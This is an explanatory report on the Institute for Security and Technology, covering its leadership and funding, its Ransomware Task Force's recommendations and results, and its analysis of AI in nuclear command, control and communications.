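# The Institute for Security and Technology: its work on AI risk, nuclear stability and cyber policy

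## What is the Institute for Security and Technology, and who runs and funds it?

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a nonprofit think tank in Oakland, California. It writes security recommendations with people from technology companies, governments and universities, then presses governments and companies to act on them. Much of its work concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so criminals can demand payment. It also studies nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes the sensors, networks, people and procedures that leaders rely on to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Its AI research deals largely with foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Some are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their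 trained parameters.

Most public information about IST comes from IST itself. Tax filings and other organizations' grant records provide an outside check on its finances, but they are little help in judging its influence.

### Founding and leadership

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) dates its founding to 2017, but its legal entity is older. IST gave 2015 as its year of formation on its 2020 tax return, which the filings site Siviq reproduces, and Granted AI's *Institute For Security And Technology* lists a tax-exemption ruling in 2016. The founders most likely registered a corporation in 2015 and began real programs in 2017. That year they held a roundtable with leading AI developers, the first event listed in *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI*, the organization's overview of its AI work. Village's directory entry, *Institute for Security and Technology (IST)*, gives 2020 as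 the founding year, but the organization only changed its name that year. It was called Technology for Global Security until July 30, 2020, and announced the new name in a post titled *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020).

Philip Reiner, co-founder and chief executive of IST, previously worked in national security. According to his IST profile, *Philip Reiner*, he was a civil servant in the Pentagon's policy office before he joined President Obama's National Security Council staff as senior director for South Asia. He also spent several years at the defense contractor Raytheon, working with its electronic warfare and remote sensing units. ORF's *Philip Reiner*, a short biography from his time at Technology for Global Security, adds that he held two earlier White House posts, as senior adviser for Afghanistan and Pakistan and as director for Pakistan.

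Reiner says IST should "embrace the velocity" of technical change while managing the risk. He sides with those who want to build safeguards alongside new technology rather than stop building it. This position depends on safeguards keeping up, and Reiner has described a case where they did not. In IST's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), he recalls a July 2025 crisis exercise that brought together leaders of AI companies and former senior officials. The company leaders waited for the officials to use powerful AI tools decisively. The officials answered that industry had the expertise and that the tools were untrustworthy and unfamiliar. Reiner took this as proof that IST's work connecting industry and government is necessary, but it could also be evidence that eight years of that work had made little progress.

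Megan Stifel became chief operating officer in September 2026. She had been chief strategy officer since at least 2022, when she first appears in the tax filings, and has often spoken for IST on ransomware. Steve Kelly, formerly of the FBI and the National Security Council, was IST's chief trust officer and now runs its work on strategic stability. Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Nicholas Leiserson runs the cybersecurity work. He worked for Congressman Jim Langevin and then was an assistant national cyber director at the White House, before joining IST in April 2025 as senior vice president for policy.

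### How it works

In 2019 IST asked its partners what they most needed from it. They wanted more trusted places to talk, people other than the usual experts, and follow-through. IST's current method more or less meets those requests. Staff choose a problem, convene a working group of people who rarely meet, and turn the discussions into published recommendations. They then track whether anyone adopts the recommendations, and issue new guidance where that seems useful.

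In 2025 IST formed a coalition of 13 national education organizations to work on school cybersecurity, because ransomware gangs were attacking school districts that had little money for defense. It published a policy memo and opinion articles, and in September 2025 it sent recommendations to a congressional working group on the fund that pays for school broadband. IST says the result is that Congress is "actively considering" letting the fund pay for cybersecurity. Considering the change is well short of passing a law, and other groups were presumably asking for the same thing.

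The SL5 Task Force applied the method to AI companies. RAND, a research organization, had proposed five levels of security for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND concluded that no one could reach it with existing tools. IST recruited more than 100 participants, including security engineers from leading AI companies, and by the end of 2025 they had finished a first draft of a standard with 43 controls. The draft covers investments with long lead times, which companies would have to begin now to have the option of Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The first two steps are complete, and the third has barely started.

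IST has reorganized itself several times around this method. By 2022 it had three pillars, described in Walker's *Rewired* (2022). Future of Digital Security covered the risks of depending on digital systems, Geopolitics of Technology covered shifts in power between states and between governments and industry, and Innovation and Catastrophic Risk covered threats to society as a whole. On September 10, 2026, IST replaced the pillars with two centers. The Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability, under Kelly, covers AI in NC3 and CATALINK, a proposed crisis communications system for national leaders. The Center for Advancing Cybersecurity, under Leiserson, covers the Ransomware Task Force and the school coalition. AI remained a separate portfolio outside both centers, and the September announcement named a president for each center but no one to lead AI. By December 2026, as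 the site menu on IST's *Giving Tuesday 2026* (2026) shows, the AI portfolio held the projects on chip exports, foundation model risk and recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved versions make further improvements.

### Research on minds, society and China

Some of IST's research falls outside its better-known programs. The oldest strand is the Digital Cognition and Democracy Initiative, which began in the summer of 2020 with money from Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist. It examined how digital technology changes thinking in ways that make people more open to disinformation and political hatred. Walker argues that technology acts first on memory, attention and reasoning, then on an individual's critical thinking, emotions and trust, and through these on society. It either manipulates mental processes or takes them over, as when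 people stop remembering what they can look up on a phone. Walker identifies 12 risks and traces them to four features of digital products: game-like design, unnaturally immersive and easy experiences, a lack of friction, and too much information. The evidence comes from expert discussion across eight working group sessions and a selection of existing literature. Walker calls the work hypothesis-building, so the 12 risks are best read as hypotheses.

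IST extended the argument to conversational AI with the Generative Identity Initiative, launched in January 2024 with funding from Omidyar Network. A report by Gabrielle Tran and Eric Davis, *The Generative Identity Initiative*, followed that December. It examines how generative AI, especially social chatbots, will affect social cohesion. The main finding it carries forward is that generative AI combines both of the earlier mechanisms, since it can manipulate users' thinking and do their thinking for them.

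IST's *Q&A* (2025), an interview with Tran and Davis, gives the example of a virtual companion that is always available and offers advice, health guidance or even a relationship. Whether such companions weaken ties between people is an empirical question, which a year of working group discussion can frame but not settle.

In *The Missing Middle* (October 2025), a paper on competition with China, Fatima Faisal Khan finds that American deep-tech companies face a systematic gap between early-stage capital and late-stage financing. Deep-tech companies are those built on hard science and engineering.

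IST's work on AI chips is more detailed. It began in May 2025 with a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to find out why companies fail to comply with export controls. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) examine the US decision in January 2026 to consider licenses for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. They cite estimates that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make that year. They conclude that the sales ease China's shortage now without achieving the apparent long-term aim of keeping Chinese firms on American chips, because Beijing limits imports and keeps building its own chips.

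Chinese firms can also rent computing power abroad through the cloud. A customer could evade a rule that triggers checks above some amount of computing by splitting a job across many small rentals. Several members of IST's working group estimated that if a job can run on ten clusters, the threshold must fall about tenfold, which would expose more lawful users to monitoring. Others replied that training a leading model takes so much more computing than ordinary research that a narrow rule could still work. The group viewed chips that report their location more favorably. The signal is accurate only to a few hundred miles, but it would help inspectors decide where to look first. All of this relies on expert judgment, press reports and outside estimates, and IST does not offer its own measurement of how many chips are diverted.

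### Money and independence

IST was tiny until 2021. The figures through 2024 come from the tax filings on ProPublica's *Institute For Security And Technology* page, and the 2025 figures come from IST's annual report, which came out before the audit.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Expenses ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 2020 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 2021 | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| 2022 | 4.41 | 2.67 |
| 2023 | 4.79 | 2.45 |
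| 2024 | 3.59 | 4.44 |
| 2025 | 9.68 | 5.68 |

Non-government grants made up 96% of revenue in 2025. IST reported about $201,000 in foreign and international government grants that year and none from the US government, although the State Department had earlier supported its work on AI and NC3. Part of the 2025 jump in revenue may reflect when pledges are recorded. In June 2025, Newmark announced $3.2 million over two years for a project on hospitals and water systems, and nonprofits often record the full amount of such a pledge immediately.

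A few foundations have provided much of IST's funding. Grantable's *Institute for Security and Technology*, which compiles foundations' tax returns, lists $8.9 million in grants between 2020 and 2024, equal to more than half of IST's revenue for those years. Newmark's foundation gave $3.7 million of it, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation $2.8 million and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation $1.5 million.

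The 2025 donor list is broader and raises the question of conflicts of interest. Amazon's cloud business AWS and Microsoft both gave money and would have to carry out the customer checks that Tang and Tran discuss. Meta, another donor, has released open-weight models, whose risks IST assesses. The German and Swiss foreign ministries pay for CATALINK. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, might instead welcome alarming findings. These opposing interests do not cancel out, because a donor often pays for a single project.

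IST's reply is its *Intellectual Independence Policy*, under which it keeps control of the work that donors sponsor, accepts money only from donors who do not try to influence its research, and does no lobbying. It also promises to publish its donors' names, its audited accounts and its tax returns. Under the policy, IST takes no positions "on particular matters", which is hard to reconcile with the recommendations it sends to Congress under its own name.

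There is no public evidence that a donor has changed an IST finding, but outsiders have little information with which to check whether this has happened. IST's donor list omits amounts and leaves some donors anonymous, and the public copy of its tax return withholds contributors' names. Foundations' own returns provide some of the missing information, but companies and foreign ministries don't file such returns.

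The board is the other safeguard. IST's *Board of Directors* page lists eleven people, including two retired senior CIA officers, a venture capitalist and several technology executives. The chair is Michael McNerney, a former cyber policy adviser at the Pentagon. The tax filings show no pay for outside directors in 2024. Two directors have ties to donors. Eli Sugarman is director of special projects at Hewlett, and Adean Mills Golub's family fund is on the 2025 donor list. Reiner also sits on the board, which sets his pay.

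## Did the Ransomware Task Force change policy, and did ransomware decline?

By IST's count, governments and companies have taken significant action on half of the 48 recommendations its Ransomware Task Force published in 2021. That count has not risen since 2023. Ransomware attacks appear to have become more common since 2021, but a smaller share of them lock the victim's systems, and most victims now refuse to pay.

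### How an attack earns money

A ransomware attack usually starts with a phishing email or an unpatched software flaw, though some criminals buy access from brokers who specialize in breaking in. The attackers move from machine to machine, copy valuable files and encrypt what they find, so the victim's systems stop working. They then demand cryptocurrency in exchange for the decryption key, and many gangs also threaten to publish the copied files. According to *Combating Ransomware*, the April 2021 report by IST's task force, one major group used this "double extortion" at the start of 2020, and at least 17 others did by the end of the year.

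Ransomware developers often license their malware to affiliates for a fee or a share of the ransom. This arrangement, called ransomware as a service, lets affiliates carry out attacks with little technical skill. Victims usually pay in Bitcoin. The criminals then swap the money into other cryptocurrencies or run it through mixing services, which blend it with legitimate funds, and cash out at an exchange, a kiosk or a trading desk. This last stage is concentrated in a small number of addresses. In 2020, 199 deposit addresses received 80% of the funds sent from ransomware wallets, and 25 of them received 46%.

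The task force proposed to disrupt the ransomware business at every stage. Security rules and grants would make break-ins harder, and internet companies would get legal protection when they blocked traffic from criminals' servers. Before paying, victims would have to look for alternatives, such as surviving copies of their data, and tell the government, which would give the authorities time to ask a cryptocurrency exchange to freeze the money. Exchanges would have to check their customers' identities, and a public fund would help victims rebuild so that they could afford to refuse to pay.

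### The 2021 report

IST formed the task force in December 2020, and its more than 60 experts wrote the report over three months in early 2021. Four of the eight co-chairs came from companies (Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Rapid7 and the insurer Resilience) and four from nonprofits, including Philip Reiner of IST and Megan Stifel, who joined IST later. Security firms and insurers know more about attacks than almost anyone, but they also stood to gain from some of the recommendations, such as tax breaks for businesses that adopt secure IT services.

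The 48 recommendations fall under four goals: deter attacks, disrupt the criminals' business model, help organizations prepare, and respond better when attacks succeed. The task force gave priority to five groups of actions:

- Governments should coordinate diplomacy and policing against ransomware, and use incentives and penalties to stop countries from sheltering the criminals.
- The United States should run a sustained campaign from the White House, with an interagency working group, a Joint Ransomware Task Force inside government and an informal hub for private companies.
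- Governments should create response and recovery funds, make victims report ransom payments, and make them consider alternatives first.
- Countries should develop one clear framework for preparing for attacks and responding to them.
- Governments should make cryptocurrency exchanges, kiosks and trading desks obey existing laws on customer identification, money laundering and terrorist financing.

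The task force thought that carrying out all of its recommendations could reduce the number of attacks within a year, but that acting on only a few probably would not. Nobody has carried out the full plan, so it is hard to judge by its results.

### The dispute over banning payments

The task force agreed that governments should discourage ransom payments, but not on whether to ban them. The case for a ban is that ransomware is a business, so criminals will move on when the money stops, and that ransoms help fund worse crimes such as human trafficking. The case against is that attacks cost criminals very little, so they would keep attacking to test whether the ban held. They would target hospitals and local governments, which are least able to stay offline, or move to countries without a ban. Some victims would pay in secret, and the criminals could then blackmail them over the payment.

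In April 2024 the co-chairs opposed an immediate ban on ransom payments. Daniel, Davis and colleagues (2024) argued in *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* that a ban would probably make the harm worse, because most organizations still could not withstand an attack. Exceptions would not solve the problem, they argued, because criminals would target exempt organizations such as hospitals, and few victims would wait for a decision on a waiver. Attacks on governments that had barred themselves from paying had not clearly fallen. The co-chairs listed 16 milestones to reach before a ban, including mandatory incident reporting, a response fund and compulsory cost-benefit reviews, and expected the work to take several years.

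They signed the memo as individuals, but Stifel has maintained a similar position at IST. She told an anniversary panel in April 2026 that a ban could "begin a game of chicken with threat actors," according to solomonh's *The Ransomware Task Force report five years later*.

This position could leave a government waiting indefinitely for every milestone to be met, because governments have done little about some of them. IST's *The Ransomware Task Force Report at Five Years* (2026) still shows no known action on four recommendations, three of which concern what a victim must do before paying.

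On December 3, 2026, the British government said it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). The ban still has to go through Parliament. The task force had suggested in 2021 that any ban should begin with public bodies, and Britain's plan goes further by including infrastructure operators. It will be a fairly direct test of opponents' prediction that criminals will keep attacking hospitals to see whether the government gives in.

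### From recommendation to policy

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022, less than a year after the task force's report. The act left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which proposed rules in April 2024. *Doubling Down*, IST's 2024 progress report, gave fall 2025 as their effective date. In her April 2026 testimony to Congress, *Online Scams, Crypto Fraud, and Digital Extortion*, Stifel described the rules as still stalled.

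Even after the rules take effect, companies will report a ransom only after paying it. The task force had wanted them to report it beforehand so that the authorities could try to freeze the money. Britain has now also backed away from requiring victims to contact the authorities before paying. Its earlier proposal would have made them get a license first. Under the December plan, medium and large organizations must report an attack within 72 hours, but they disclose a payment only after making it.

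Disclosure rules can also give criminals a new way to threaten victims. Shortly after the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring public companies to disclose serious incidents within four days, a ransomware gang filed a complaint with the commission alleging that one of its victims had missed the deadline.

International cooperation has gone further. The task force called for a coalition of governments, and in October 2021 the White House brought together officials from 30 nations to launch the International Counter Ransomware Initiative. By April 2026 it had more than 76 member states and organizations, with IST on its private-sector advisory panel. In 2023 the members declared that their governments should not pay ransoms. The initiative has made little visible progress with countries that shelter criminals, above all Russia. Russian police arrested members of the REvil gang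 in January 2022, but the prospect of further cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

Police operations against the gangs also became larger and more frequent, with mixed results. US authorities disrupted the BlackCat group in December 2023, but it re-formed and attacked Change Healthcare, a large American health-payments company. In February 2024 American and British police seized the websites of LockBit, then one of the most prolific gangs, along with more than $110 million in bitcoin, and identified about 200 of its affiliates. LockBit was back within days, and IST wrote at the time that it was too early to judge the operation. By 2026 Stifel was more confident, and told Congress that takedowns had pushed once-prolific groups into obscurity. The evidence since 2024 mostly supports her on the individual gangs, but it is much less clear whether the takedowns reduced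 ransomware as a whole.

The 2021 infrastructure law created a cybersecurity grant program for state and local governments and a federal Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, both in line with the report, but that support has since weakened. Congress let the grant money lapse in 2025, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill that would have moved all the money in the recovery fund into CISA's ordinary budget.

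### IST's scorecard

IST has tracked the 48 recommendations since 2022.

| Date | Significant action | Preliminary action | No known action |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 12 | 29 | 7 |
| May 2023 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| April 2024 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| April 2026 | 24 | 20 | 4 |

IST's *The Ransomware Task Force* (2022) labelled its top category for 2022 "tangible" rather than "significant" action, so the doubling in the following year may partly reflect a change of label. IST's *Ransomware Task Force (RTF)* page reported that, in April 2025, 24 recommendations had still not seen substantial progress, many of them because they needed new laws. In the 2026 count, two recommendations moved up, on sharing insurance data and on drawing up lists of criminal targets, while two moved down, on the state grants and on a network for sharing incident reports. IST described this as slowed progress, but the net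 change over three years was zero.

IST grades action on its own recommendations, and its 2026 chart doesn't state what separates "preliminary" from "significant" action. The grades measure what governments and companies did, whether or not it reduced attacks. IST can also grade generously. It rated action on the incident-sharing network as significant in 2024, but wrote in the same report that the United States and its partners had yet to create a standard reporting format or a clearinghouse, and the network was defunct by 2026.

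### Did the task force cause the changes?

The task force published its report on April 29, 2021. On May 7 a criminal group attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries gasoline and jet fuel to much of the eastern United States. The company shut its pipelines for six days, and fuel ran short across the Southeast. On May 14 another gang crippled Ireland's health service, and on May 30 a third hit JBS, the world's largest meat processor. In mid-June President Biden raised ransomware with President Putin in person. Any government would have acted after three such attacks in little more than three weeks, and IST's 2024 report itself describes Washington as quick to act after them.

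Some of the policies were under way before the report came out. The Department of Homeland Security began a ransomware "sprint" in March 2021, and the Justice Department had already formed its own ransomware task force. The idea of a power to declare a "cyber disaster," which the Ransomware Task Force endorsed, came from an earlier body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission.

IST staff are fairly careful about claiming credit for particular laws. Asked about direct impact in IST's *The Ransomware Task Force at 5 Years*, they call the 2021 funding "consistent with" the recommendations and say the reporting act "aligned with" them. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, likewise treated the international initiative as meeting a recommendation, but that doesn't show that the recommendation led to the initiative.

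The best evidence of influence is the wording of the reporting act, which set up a Joint Ransomware Task Force to coordinate a nationwide campaign against ransomware. Both the name and the job match the 2021 report, so Congress probably took at least those from it. Most likely, the attacks created the demand for action, and the Institute's task force had a detailed list of recommendations ready when officials looked for one. That probably made the response faster and more coherent, though officials would very likely have responded in some way without it.

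### Attacks and payments since 2021

Ransomware has not declined, measured by either known incidents or ransom payments. About 3,000 incidents came to light in 2022 and 8,000 in 2025, according to figures given at the anniversary panel. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid nearly $350 million in 2020 and $602 million in 2021. Payments dipped in 2022, then passed $1 billion in 2023. Stifel cites one tracking firm's estimate of just under $1 billion for 2025, almost three times the 2020 figure.

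Both measures are unreliable. Researchers find many victims by watching the sites where gangs post stolen files, so a rise in data theft can look like a rise in attacks. Many victims never contact the police. The FBI received reports of only $32 million in ransomware losses and $122 million in data-extortion losses in 2025. At an IST event in May 2023, David Ring of the FBI's cyber division would say only that attacks were "in between" up and down, according to Tech Newsday's *Ransomware Task Force report two years later*. The delay to the reporting act matters partly because the act was meant to settle such questions.

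The type of attack has changed more clearly. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found encryption in 39% of its extortion cases in 2024 and 31% in 2025. The number of its cases involving only data theft rose nearly eightfold over five years. Stifel calls this a better outcome, and for a hospital it surely is, since stolen records do less immediate harm than disabled computers. But the gangs have moved toward smaller organizations and other countries. Two attacks in Britain in 2025 cost its economy billions.

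A smaller share of victims also seems to be paying. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, puts the share in the United States at about 25%, which IST calls a notable decrease from 2021. The size of the decrease depends on the baseline. The task force's 2021 report cited surveys of IT professionals around the world in which 27% of victims had paid, but surveys and a response firm's cases cover different victims, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If payment rates have fallen while attacks multiplied, that would explain why total payments were about as high in 2025 as in 2023.

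Stifel attributes these changes to backups, better detection software and police takedowns, and credits the task force's members and partners with a significant effect. Some of the improvement would have come anyway. Insurers were losing money on ransomware, and the task force expected them to start demanding better security from their customers. Stealing data for extortion was also spreading fast in 2020, before the report.

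### Cyber work beyond the 2021 report

IST followed the report with more practical help for organizations that cannot afford a security team. The Blueprint for Ransomware Defense gives small and medium-sized businesses 40 basic safeguards from a widely used set of security controls. IST has tested the list against data from Resilience by comparing the safeguards with the points where companies' defenses failed, as reported in Inside Cybersecurity's *Nonprofit-led ransomware task force offers progress report on effectiveness of proposed blueprint*. This is a better test than counting policies because it concerns what stops an attack.

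UnDisruptable27, the project on hospitals and water systems that Craig Newmark funds, deals with hostile states as well as criminals. Its name refers to 2027, the year by which China's leaders want their military to be able to invade Taiwan. Chinese military units have already broken into American water systems, and a hospital can run for only about four hours without water. Josh Corman, who leads the project, favors physical changes that limit the damage if hackers get in, such as "circuit breakers" for water pressure. The team spent 2025 developing its method and planned to take it to utilities in 2026. It eventually aimed to reach about 6,000 hospital communities. The K-12 Cyber Defense Coalition does similar work for schools, but through funding and policy.

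IST has also turned to services that many kinds of criminals share. One is the residential proxy network, which routes traffic through home devices to hide its origin. Google saw 550 threat actors using one such network in a single week of January 2026. Another is the registration of fake web addresses. Stifel cites a study in which 20 of roughly 3,000 accredited registrars accounted for 84% of the malicious domains in its sample. Pressure on a few companies could therefore inconvenience many criminals. The task force made a similar argument about cryptocurrency addresses in 2021.

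### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

IST expects AI to help both attackers and defenders. Stifel, citing IST's 2024 study *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, warned Congress that AI agents able to plan and carry out break-ins could open cybercrime to people with far less skill. AI can also write convincing phishing messages and sort stolen data. Her largest worry is that it will find software flaws quickly. Defenders have long relied on flaws being hard to find, and on having some time to install a released fix before attacks on unpatched systems become widespread. She said defensive uses may dominate over time, but only if the tools reach organizations that have never had advanced security products.

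Attackers have adopted AI faster than IST once expected. In its April 2024 progress report, IST predicted that the more sophisticated uses of AI for extortion would "likely take much longer to emerge" than better phishing. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an intrusion in which AI agents had done most of the work. Early in 2026, an attacker appears to have used AI to turn data stolen from the Mexican government into more than 2,500 structured intelligence reports. IST now says that attackers make their demands harder to refuse by analyzing stolen files.

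Software flaws became an urgent question in April 2026, when Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations so that they could repair their software first. Stifel treated the company's claims about the model as still unproven. Others at the anniversary panel were more alarmed. Jen Ellis, a co-chair of the task force, said, "We are not prepared for the tsunami." Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) partly supports both views, concluding that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards.

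So far this favors large defenders over small ones. A bank or software company can use such a model to find and fix its own flaws. A school district or water utility mostly waits for its suppliers' fixes and may install them late. Ransomware gangs increasingly attack these kinds of organizations. These organizations also have less help than before, because CISA has reportedly lost a third of its staff and the federal government has canceled the subsidized security services that many state and local governments used.

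## What does IST say about AI in nuclear command, and what does it propose?

IST assumes that nuclear-armed states will put more AI into their command systems, and it tries to make that safer rather than prevent it. It wants people to keep control of nuclear decisions, states to test AI to common standards, and leaders to have a hotline that works when other networks fail. The United States, China, Britain and France have all endorsed human control in some form, though there is no public evidence that IST brought this about. No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted the hotline.

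### From a missile launch to the president's decision

Each nuclear-armed state organizes NC3 differently. The American version is the best documented, and by some estimates it contains more than 200 ground, air and space systems. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how a warning would move through it. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, and ground radars track the missile. Computers look for signs such as a ballistic trajectory and flag readings that pass a preset threshold. The United States requires at least two independent kinds of sensor to detect a threat, so a satellite detection needs confirmation from, for example, a radar. Senior officials at a command center then review the alert and, if it is credible, pass it up the chain of command.

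Decision-support software calculates where each missile will land and when, compares the tracks with intelligence, and sets out options. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. If the president gives the order, other software composes an authenticated message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Very-low-frequency transmitters can reach submarines underwater, and Navy E-6B aircraft can relay orders if an attack destroys ground stations.

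The table combines examples from Saltini and colleagues with others from Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025).

| Function | Automation or AI in use | What IST expects |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Rule-based software that recognizes a launch and its path | Models that separate warheads from decoys and notice unusual military activity |
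| Data fusion | Pathfinder, which combines more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command | Faster merging of satellite, radar and intelligence data |
| Decision support | Software that calculates trajectories and presents options | Systems that recommend courses of action within moments |
| Targeting | Planning software that relies on fixed flight profiles | Constant re-ranking of targets as new intelligence arrives |
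| Communications | Software that composes authenticated orders | Rerouting of messages during an attack |

Machine learning also predicts when equipment will fail. This is probably among the safer uses, since a false alarm costs only an unnecessary inspection.

The right-hand column is partly guesswork because much of the American system is classified. Saltini and colleagues infer likely uses from official statements and contractors' descriptions, and some of the inferences are weak. They conclude that the United States is very likely already integrating cutting-edge AI, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with American nuclear weapons laboratories. But a laboratory can test a model on nuclear questions without anyone connecting it to NC3. They also expect a Navy data link to use AI, although its maker, BAE Systems, doesn't mention AI in its description.

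### Narrow software and general models

According to Mishra and Reiner, the AI in NC3 today is mainly narrow, meaning that each program does one task, such as recognizing a launch, and cannot apply what it has learned to another. Planners have preferred deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, because engineers can trace and check how they reach a result. Newer general models can handle text, images and sensor data together, plan a series of steps and operate other software. These abilities would make them useful to a commander's staff, but nobody could test them in advance on every situation they might encounter.

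Keeping AI narrow is only a partial safeguard, because a narrow program can still be opaque. A deep neural network that only classifies satellite images may have hundreds of layers, and engineers cannot read its rules as they can with rule-based software. Mishra and Reiner obscure this point when they describe expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgment, as both deterministic and able to improve with experience, since a program that keeps learning may answer the same question differently next year.

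US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise covers warning and analysis as well as launch, but it does not specify what the human must be able to check. An officer who approves a threat assessment without seeing the data behind it adds little protection, despite being in the loop. Strategic Command also wants AI to "accelerate" human decisions, a marked change from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI directly.

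### How AI could make nuclear war more or less likely

A false warning is the most direct danger. Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. The numbers in the following example are invented and do not come from IST or any real system. If the chance of an attack in a given period is one in a million, a billion periods would include about 1,000 attacks. A system that detects 99% of attacks would catch about 990 of them. If it also raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods without an attack, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would signal a real attack.

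A second, equally accurate sensor whose errors were unrelated to the first's would raise that chance to about 99%. The American two-sensor rule depends on this independence, which careless data fusion could destroy. If one AI model processes both feeds, a single error or piece of planted data could make both sensors appear to confirm an attack. The chance of attack before the alarm also matters. In a crisis where it was one in 1,000, a single alarm would raise it to about 91%. An AI system that wrongly reported growing hostility could therefore make a later false alarm much more convincing.

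Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make all of this worse, particularly when leaders have only minutes to decide. AI could give them more time by processing a warning faster, or it could lead everyone to expect a faster decision. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants in IST's research for the State Department insisted that any AI in NC3 should lengthen the time available to check for false alarms and deception.

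A state may also fear its rival's AI. If better image analysis let the rival find the state's mobile missiles, the state might fire them early in a crisis rather than lose them. It may also suspect that the rival skipped safety tests in the rush to deploy. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so an attack on one during a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

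AI could also reduce some of these dangers. Software that is better at telling warheads from other objects would cut false alarms, and AI could keep messages moving through a damaged network. Analysts already use computer vision to study other states' nuclear activities, and this work could help verify an agreement. IST does not estimate how these benefits compare with the risks, and it probably could not because the systems are so secret.

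### Workshops and exercises since 2018

IST's first project on the subject, in 2018, was a joint study with a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory of what AI would mean for warfare and global stability, according to IST's *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. In January 2019 IST, the Nautilus Institute and Stanford's Preventive Defense Project held a meeting on modernizing nuclear command, control and communications. That year IST also published papers on the command systems of all nine nuclear-armed states. These are useful because analysts tend to assume that other countries' systems resemble the American one, which they know best.

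The State Department's arms control bureau then sponsored the research for the February 2023 report. Wehsener and colleagues held roundtables, two workshops and a tabletop exercise. In the exercise, players advised national leaders during a crisis among four fictional countries. Over successive rounds, they decided whether to adopt AI, responded to a rival's AI, and dealt with merged data streams, decision-support software, attacks on that software, and AI targeting.

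The players trusted human sources more than machines, the opposite of automation bias, although some also warned of that bias. This is weak evidence of how real leaders would behave. The participants included AI researchers who knew what to ask, and Wehsener and colleagues think decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. Wehsener and colleagues also did not measure how much more the players trusted human sources.

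The players mostly accepted a program meant to limit casualties but disagreed sharply over one that assessed the risk of escalation. Some would have left AI systems running in a crisis to measure their accuracy, though they were not comfortable relying on them. Technical participants thought it was safer for an algorithm to suggest ideas for analysts to check than to confirm what analysts already suspected. Analysts would find it hard to keep those two uses separate if a missile appeared to be minutes away.

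Wehsener and colleagues saw little prospect of a treaty on AI in nuclear systems. Major powers were reluctant to restrict the technology, and it was unclear whether a treaty should cover AI systems themselves or only certain uses. The report instead recommends confidence-building measures, steps short of a treaty that lower the risk of misreading another state. They fall into four groups:

- States could renounce or limit AI in certain weapons and in NC3.
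- Governments and companies could agree on standards for testing and responsible use.
- Governments could improve crisis communication, for example with new hotlines and response teams for AI incidents.
- Officials, companies and researchers could train together and share knowledge, including across rival states.

Each group ranges from easy steps that a country can take alone to harder ones that require several countries to cooperate. An official can announce that people will control every launch, but rivals can't easily confirm it. An agreement with inspections would be more convincing but much harder to negotiate. Sharing test methods could make everyone's systems more reliable, but participants worried that sharing too much would help an adversary improve its own systems.

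Three of the report's authors also contributed to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a 2023 workshop that OpenAI held with a security research lab at Berkeley. The proceedings applied confidence-building measures to foundation models in general, and proposed steps including crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published model documentation and joint exercises. AI companies could do much of this without waiting for governments.

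IST returned to NC3 in April 2025 with a one-day exercise in Washington for more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. IST's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes the exercise's four hypothetical worlds, which range from an "AI Stability Zone" to an "AI Arms Race." They differ in how much states use AI, how they govern it and how closely people supervise it. For each world, participants considered warning, decision support and targeting over the next five years. The organizers deliberately left out artificial general intelligence, so the exercise offers little evidence about systems that could do most of a staff officer's work.

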